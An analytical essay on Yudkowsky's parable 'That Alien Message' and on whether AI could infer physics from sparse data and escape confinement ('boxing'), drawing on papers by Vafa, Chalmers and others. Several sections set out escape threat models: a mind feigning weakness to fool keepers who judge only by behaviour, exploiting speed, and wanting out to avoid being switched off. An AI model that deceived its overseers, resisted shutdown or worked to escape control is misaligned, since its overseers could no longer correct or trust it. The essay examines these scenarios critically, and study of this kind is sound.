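Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits. The model had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and its training data covered 10 million solar systems in 20 billion tokens, the units of data a transformer processes. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

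The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They also had it predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), didn't include distance.

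For comparison, the researchers gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, and from its answers the program recovered Newton's law every time. Having the masses was an advantage, because a planet's orbit reveals very little about its mass, for the same reason that heavy and light apples fall at the same rate. But that advantage can't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

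In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

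The result depended on how many earlier positions the model used. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles the work of Kepler, who described the planets' orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. With only the two latest positions, the model's activity encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. The researchers chose two because they already knew that in Newton's mechanics two successive positions are enough to determine the next. Because the model never output a law, they also had to know to look for force in its activity. The model that used 100 positions predicted orbits better, so training for prediction alone would not favour the Newtonian one.

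In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) see a similar trend across physics. Early AI systems searched for explicit equations, but the best-known recent ones, such as the protein model AlphaFold, predict very accurately without providing a clear theory.

Other researchers have tried giving AI most of what Einstein had. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a similar attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher who used only material from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of physical effects and of Einstein's thought experiment about an accelerating lift. When he asked about light knocking electrons out of metal, one answer was that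 light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the quantum explanation. The model mostly failed, and imitated the language of old texts.

Later models were trained on more text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of historical text. Its cutoff falls after special relativity and two years before general relativity, which suits Hassabis's test well. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Its training text runs up to 1930, which is too late for a test of relativity.

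Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. Nick Levine and colleagues found that a model whose training data they had cut off at 1930 could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, which Zhang attributes to wrongly dated documents and digitisation errors. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a modern model to forget what it knows doesn't work reliably either.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are structurally unable to make discoveries like Einstein's. In Zahavy's view, Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, so he must have reached his starting assumptions by a creative leap that these models cannot make. Yudkowsky starts from the same history and concludes that a good enough reasoner needs few observations. Results from the historical models can't settle this disagreement, because those models are small and were trained on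 much less text than leading models. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Zhang, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit study, called the disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. The disproof is some evidence against a structural barrier to new ideas, but a mathematical disproof needs no observations, so it leaves open how many frames of a falling apple would be enough to infer general relativity.

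## Does the story show that a superintelligence could not be kept confined?

To get past its keepers, an AI would need to understand them and have some way of affecting them, but it wouldn't need general relativity. *AI boxing* means confining an AI by restricting what it can observe and what it can affect. Many people find this reassuring because an AI that has seen very little and can answer only through a narrow channel doesn't seem to know enough to do damage.

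Yudkowsky wrote the parable against the intuition that a confined mind will stay ignorant. If his humans can learn so much from a few frames, keepers can't count on ignorance and have to limit what the mind does. But a mind that knows everything about its confinement can still be unable to escape. The humans in *That Alien Message* get out because they also think far faster than the aliens, who badly underestimate them.

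### How much depends on speed

Half a billion years pass for the humans in three alien days, so they live about 60 billion times faster:

(5 × 10⁸ years × 365 days per year) ÷ 3 days ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰

The ten years between frames are about five milliseconds for the aliens. The humans have a working theory of physics by the seventh frame, sixty years after the first, which is 31 milliseconds for the aliens and shorter than a human blink.

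From the aliens' side, the channel is wide. They send about 190 frames a second, or some 800 million bits a second, many times the rate of a high-definition film over the internet. They send the 52 gigabytes that the humans receive before anyone explains how to signal back in less than nine minutes. The data are sparse only relative to the time the humans have to think about them.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the humans' success comes from their intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks our own civilization would come up with the right ideas if it had ten years for each frame. Without their speed, even a planet of Einsteins would have only nine minutes with those 52 gigabytes before the aliens wanted an answer.

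Here is what smaller ratios would give the humans if the aliens kept to the same schedule:

| Speed ratio | Time to think between frames | One alien second | Three alien days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 billion | 10 years | 1,900 years | 500 million years |
| 1 million | 86 minutes | 12 days | 8,200 years |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 17 minutes | 8 years |
| 10 | 0.05 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 days |

In the story, the humans take 30 alien minutes, or about 3.5 million of their own years, to learn the aliens' psychology and talk them into allowing wider access. If the humans ran only a million times faster than the aliens, those 3.5 million years would last three and a half alien years. The humans surely didn't need all that time, since they spent much of it waiting for slow replies. Still, it is easier to believe that the aliens would notice nothing for half an hour than for several years.

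A commenter called bambi made fun of the story's assumptions, writing that we could be in danger if we build an AI as smart as billions of very smart people, run it a hundred trillion times faster than ourselves and ignore it, so we shouldn't do that. (The speed in the story is less than a thousandth of that.) Another reader agreed that we would lose if we did this, but replied that avoiding one danger doesn't protect us from others. The reply is right that bambi's joke doesn't show that slower AIs are safe, but the story makes no argument about slower AIs either.

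Part of the advantage does remain at modest ratios. At a thousand to one, if a committee takes a week to decide, the AI has 19 years to prepare for the decision. An AI could also make up for some lost speed by running many copies of itself, though only on work that it can divide among them.

### The keepers' mistake

The ending depends even more on how badly the aliens misjudge the humans. Aliens who knew how capable the humans were could have slowed the simulation, sent fewer frames or never taught them to reply. Greater intelligence might not have saved the humans then. One commenter pointed out that people are smarter than grizzly bears and the Ebola virus but can still lose to either.

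Keepers can't judge correctly just by deciding to, though. The humans pretend to be stupid, and the aliens seem to know them only by their answers. Anyone who sees only a mind's behaviour may be unable to tell a weak mind from a strong one acting weak, so underdetermination can work against the keepers too. The aliens had an option that the humans lacked, because they ran the simulation and could presumably have looked inside it or run it again with different inputs. For every second that passed in their world, they would have had 1,900 years of history to inspect if the simulation ran 60 billion times faster, but only 17 minutes if it ran a thousand times faster.

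### From a falling rock to a mind

The humans also have to understand the aliens well enough to persuade them. The commenter Nick doubted that an AI could deduce our psychology from a video of a falling rock. Nick's objection was that the bits in the video might have nothing to do with psychology, not that there were too few of them. Yudkowsky grants that irrelevant bits would reveal nothing about psychology.

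Marcello replied that the video might reveal facts about gravity, air, the camera, and the chemistry of the planet and the light source, as well as the fact that its makers see instead of using sonar. Another reader, Caledonian, objected that this assumed an AI that already knew about planets, gravitational fields, optics and the appearance of minerals. Marcello answered that, with a long enough video, an AI could in principle try every possible body of background knowledge and keep whichever explained the video best. Marcello conceded that nobody has the computing power for this, but added that intelligence can shorten some searches that look impossible.

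Nick finally answered that these facts would narrow the possibilities without settling how to manipulate anyone. Evolution could produce many kinds of mind even among oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision on a planet the size of ours, unless it tends strongly towards one kind. This seems right. Suppose the video cuts a million equally likely psychologies down to a thousand. If the video fits all thousand equally well, thinking about it more won't separate them, but ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could. Another reader similarly argued that physics might suggest first guesses about psychology, but the AI would have to ask questions to make them precise enough to use. Keepers who talk with a confined AI therefore give it a kind of evidence that it couldn't get from a rock.

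Yudkowsky's humans can watch the aliens themselves, so they don't rely on rocks either. Their evolutionary psychologists ask how such stupid creatures could have built a technological civilization, and conclude that the aliens probably evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genetic material and brain content. The only sign that the humans understand the aliens correctly is that their plan works, which was Yudkowsky's choice as the author.

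### Fiction and hostility

One reader warned others not to change their beliefs because of a work of fiction, and called the difference in speed completely unrealistic. Another replied that such stories help counter the common mistake of treating "I can't easily think of how X could possibly be true" as evidence that X is false. The first reader agreed but still wouldn't use the story as evidence in an argument, except against someone who assumed that machines must think at human speed.

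Readers can check some of the story's steps for themselves, such as the need for three frames to measure an acceleration, and those steps hold outside the story too. Readers can check very few of the steps in the second half. For example, they have to take it on trust when the narrator says that persuading the aliens isn't difficult.

A commenter called Unknown objected that Yudkowsky seems to make the humans unfriendly without saying so. Unknown expected real people in their position to be careful and perhaps want to get out, but to be happy to cooperate with their simulators. A second reader thought that the humans would want to move to the outer world and that the simulators wouldn't help them. Unknown saw no reason to refuse an AI that wanted a body. Years later the second reader added that the humans couldn't count on the aliens to protect the computer they lived on from threats such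 as an asteroid. If the aliens were like us, this reader expected war as soon as the humans tried to control their own future.

The humans have a reason to escape even if they don't hate anyone, because they don't want the aliens to switch them off. Almost any goal would give a mind the same reason, since it can't pursue the goal once it has stopped running. Boxing matters as long as the AI wants something it can't get inside the box. Whether the AI would do harm once it was out is a separate question, and Yudkowsky never says what happens to the aliens.

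Because Yudkowsky casts people as the AI, readers also attribute human motives to the AI, such as fear of death and dislike of captivity. A real AI might have neither. Another commenter argued that it might also lack the concern for others that led Unknown to expect cooperation.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a much stricter box than the aliens'. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about one of his talks, reports that he proposed creating advanced AI by simulated evolution in a virtual world, which he thought was the most plausible and safest route. His rules for a "leakproof singularity" included "no red pills", after the pill that lets people leave the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*.

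In a paper the following year, Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof world would be impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that had no effect on us would be useless, and even watching it lets some information out. Some information also gets in, because people design the virtual world and their choices may reveal something about them. Chalmers therefore advised against talking to the AI or giving it information about us, and recommended designing its world with as few quirks as possible. Even then, he expected that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. It might consider the possibility that it had designers, and plan for various kinds.

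Yudkowsky's aliens do the opposite of what Chalmers advised by sending pictures of themselves and teaching the humans to talk. The story therefore can't show how well a stricter box would work. Chalmers gives reasons for his pessimism, but like Yudkowsky he assumes that a superintelligence could easily work out what would persuade us.

Chalmers still recommended putting early AI systems in virtual worlds, which he thought was almost certainly safer than giving them physical bodies. The computer that runs the virtual world limits how fast anything in it can think, and its operators can slow it further while they study the AIs. He preferred slowing the simulation to switching it off, which he thought would be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious. So he thought boxing could help for a while, with systems not yet far more intelligent than us.

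Yudkowsky drew a more drastic conclusion. In a *Time* article of March 2023, he asked readers to imagine a hostile superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds". It would start out confined to computers, but he didn't expect it to stay there for long. The scenario is the same as the parable's, except that the AI is now the alien civilization. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) is a column about the article and its prediction that everyone on Earth would die.

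The speed advantage in the article is much smaller than in the parable. At a million to one, three days would still give the AI about 8,200 years to think, longer than people have had writing. But the article gives no more evidence for such an advantage than the parable does.

The historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, places the alien comparison in a longer tradition. The founders of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, worked during the Cold War, when they had good reason to wonder how civilizations end. In 1965, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky wrote that the creation of artificial intelligent beings was a crisis that might destroy a civilization. Charbonneau argues that such scientists projected their worries about Earth onto the universe. The worries may still be right, and Charbonneau doesn't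 treat them as foolish, but the projection is a reason not to think the alien picture more likely because it is vivid.

### AI that has read what people wrote

AI companies in 2026 break Chalmers's rule about information before they confine a model, because they train it on an enormous amount of human writing, including much about how people think, argue and deceive one another. Chalmers noted that an AI with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology.

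As Yudkowsky warned, keepers of such a model can't rely on its ignorance, but the reason has little to do with how much it could infer from a few frames. In August 2026, the evaluator METR investigated a failure of isolation among OpenAI's agents, and that failure didn't depend on inference from sparse data either.

Current AI systems are poor at learning from small amounts of data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to about a million times as many. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data for their self-driving cars, even counting everything the teenager has seen in 16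 years.

One objection is that evolution did our training for us. Patel answers that the human genome, at what he says is 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold what a model learns, since leading models take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning. Another objection is that people also learn from sights and sounds, which could bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people take in much less of this data and are just as intelligent.

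Larger models do learn more from each example, so one might expect size to close the gap. Patel tests this with a formula that researchers fitted to the performance of language models in 2022:

prediction error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large removes only the middle term. For a model that already balances size and data to make the best use of computing power, the published constants (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) imply that infinite size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5 (Patel says roughly ten). He concludes that people learn in some way that today's methods don't match at any size. The formula describes only those methods, so it can't rule out better ones.

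*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, builds on that possibility. It doesn't name Patel's essay but answers the general objection that AI needs too much data to advance very quickly. Forethought expects AI to become good enough at AI research to invent learning methods that need no more data than people do. It points out that a learning method can work in many areas, even though a trained network is often bad at anything new. For example, the method behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go.

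Human brains show that efficient learning is possible. Models already learn more efficiently from material in their context than they do in training, even though their parameters don't change.

Forethought concedes that the first AIs to match human researchers will probably still be inefficient learners. They will have learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations, but will have none for the methods they invent. Forethought expects this and other data shortages to slow progress during the explosion, though it would be surprised if they more than doubled the time needed. It also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

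If Forethought is right, the gap Patel describes could close fairly quickly once AI takes over the research. But an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would still fall far short of the parable's standard, since Yudkowsky says even Einstein was a million light-years from using his data efficiently.
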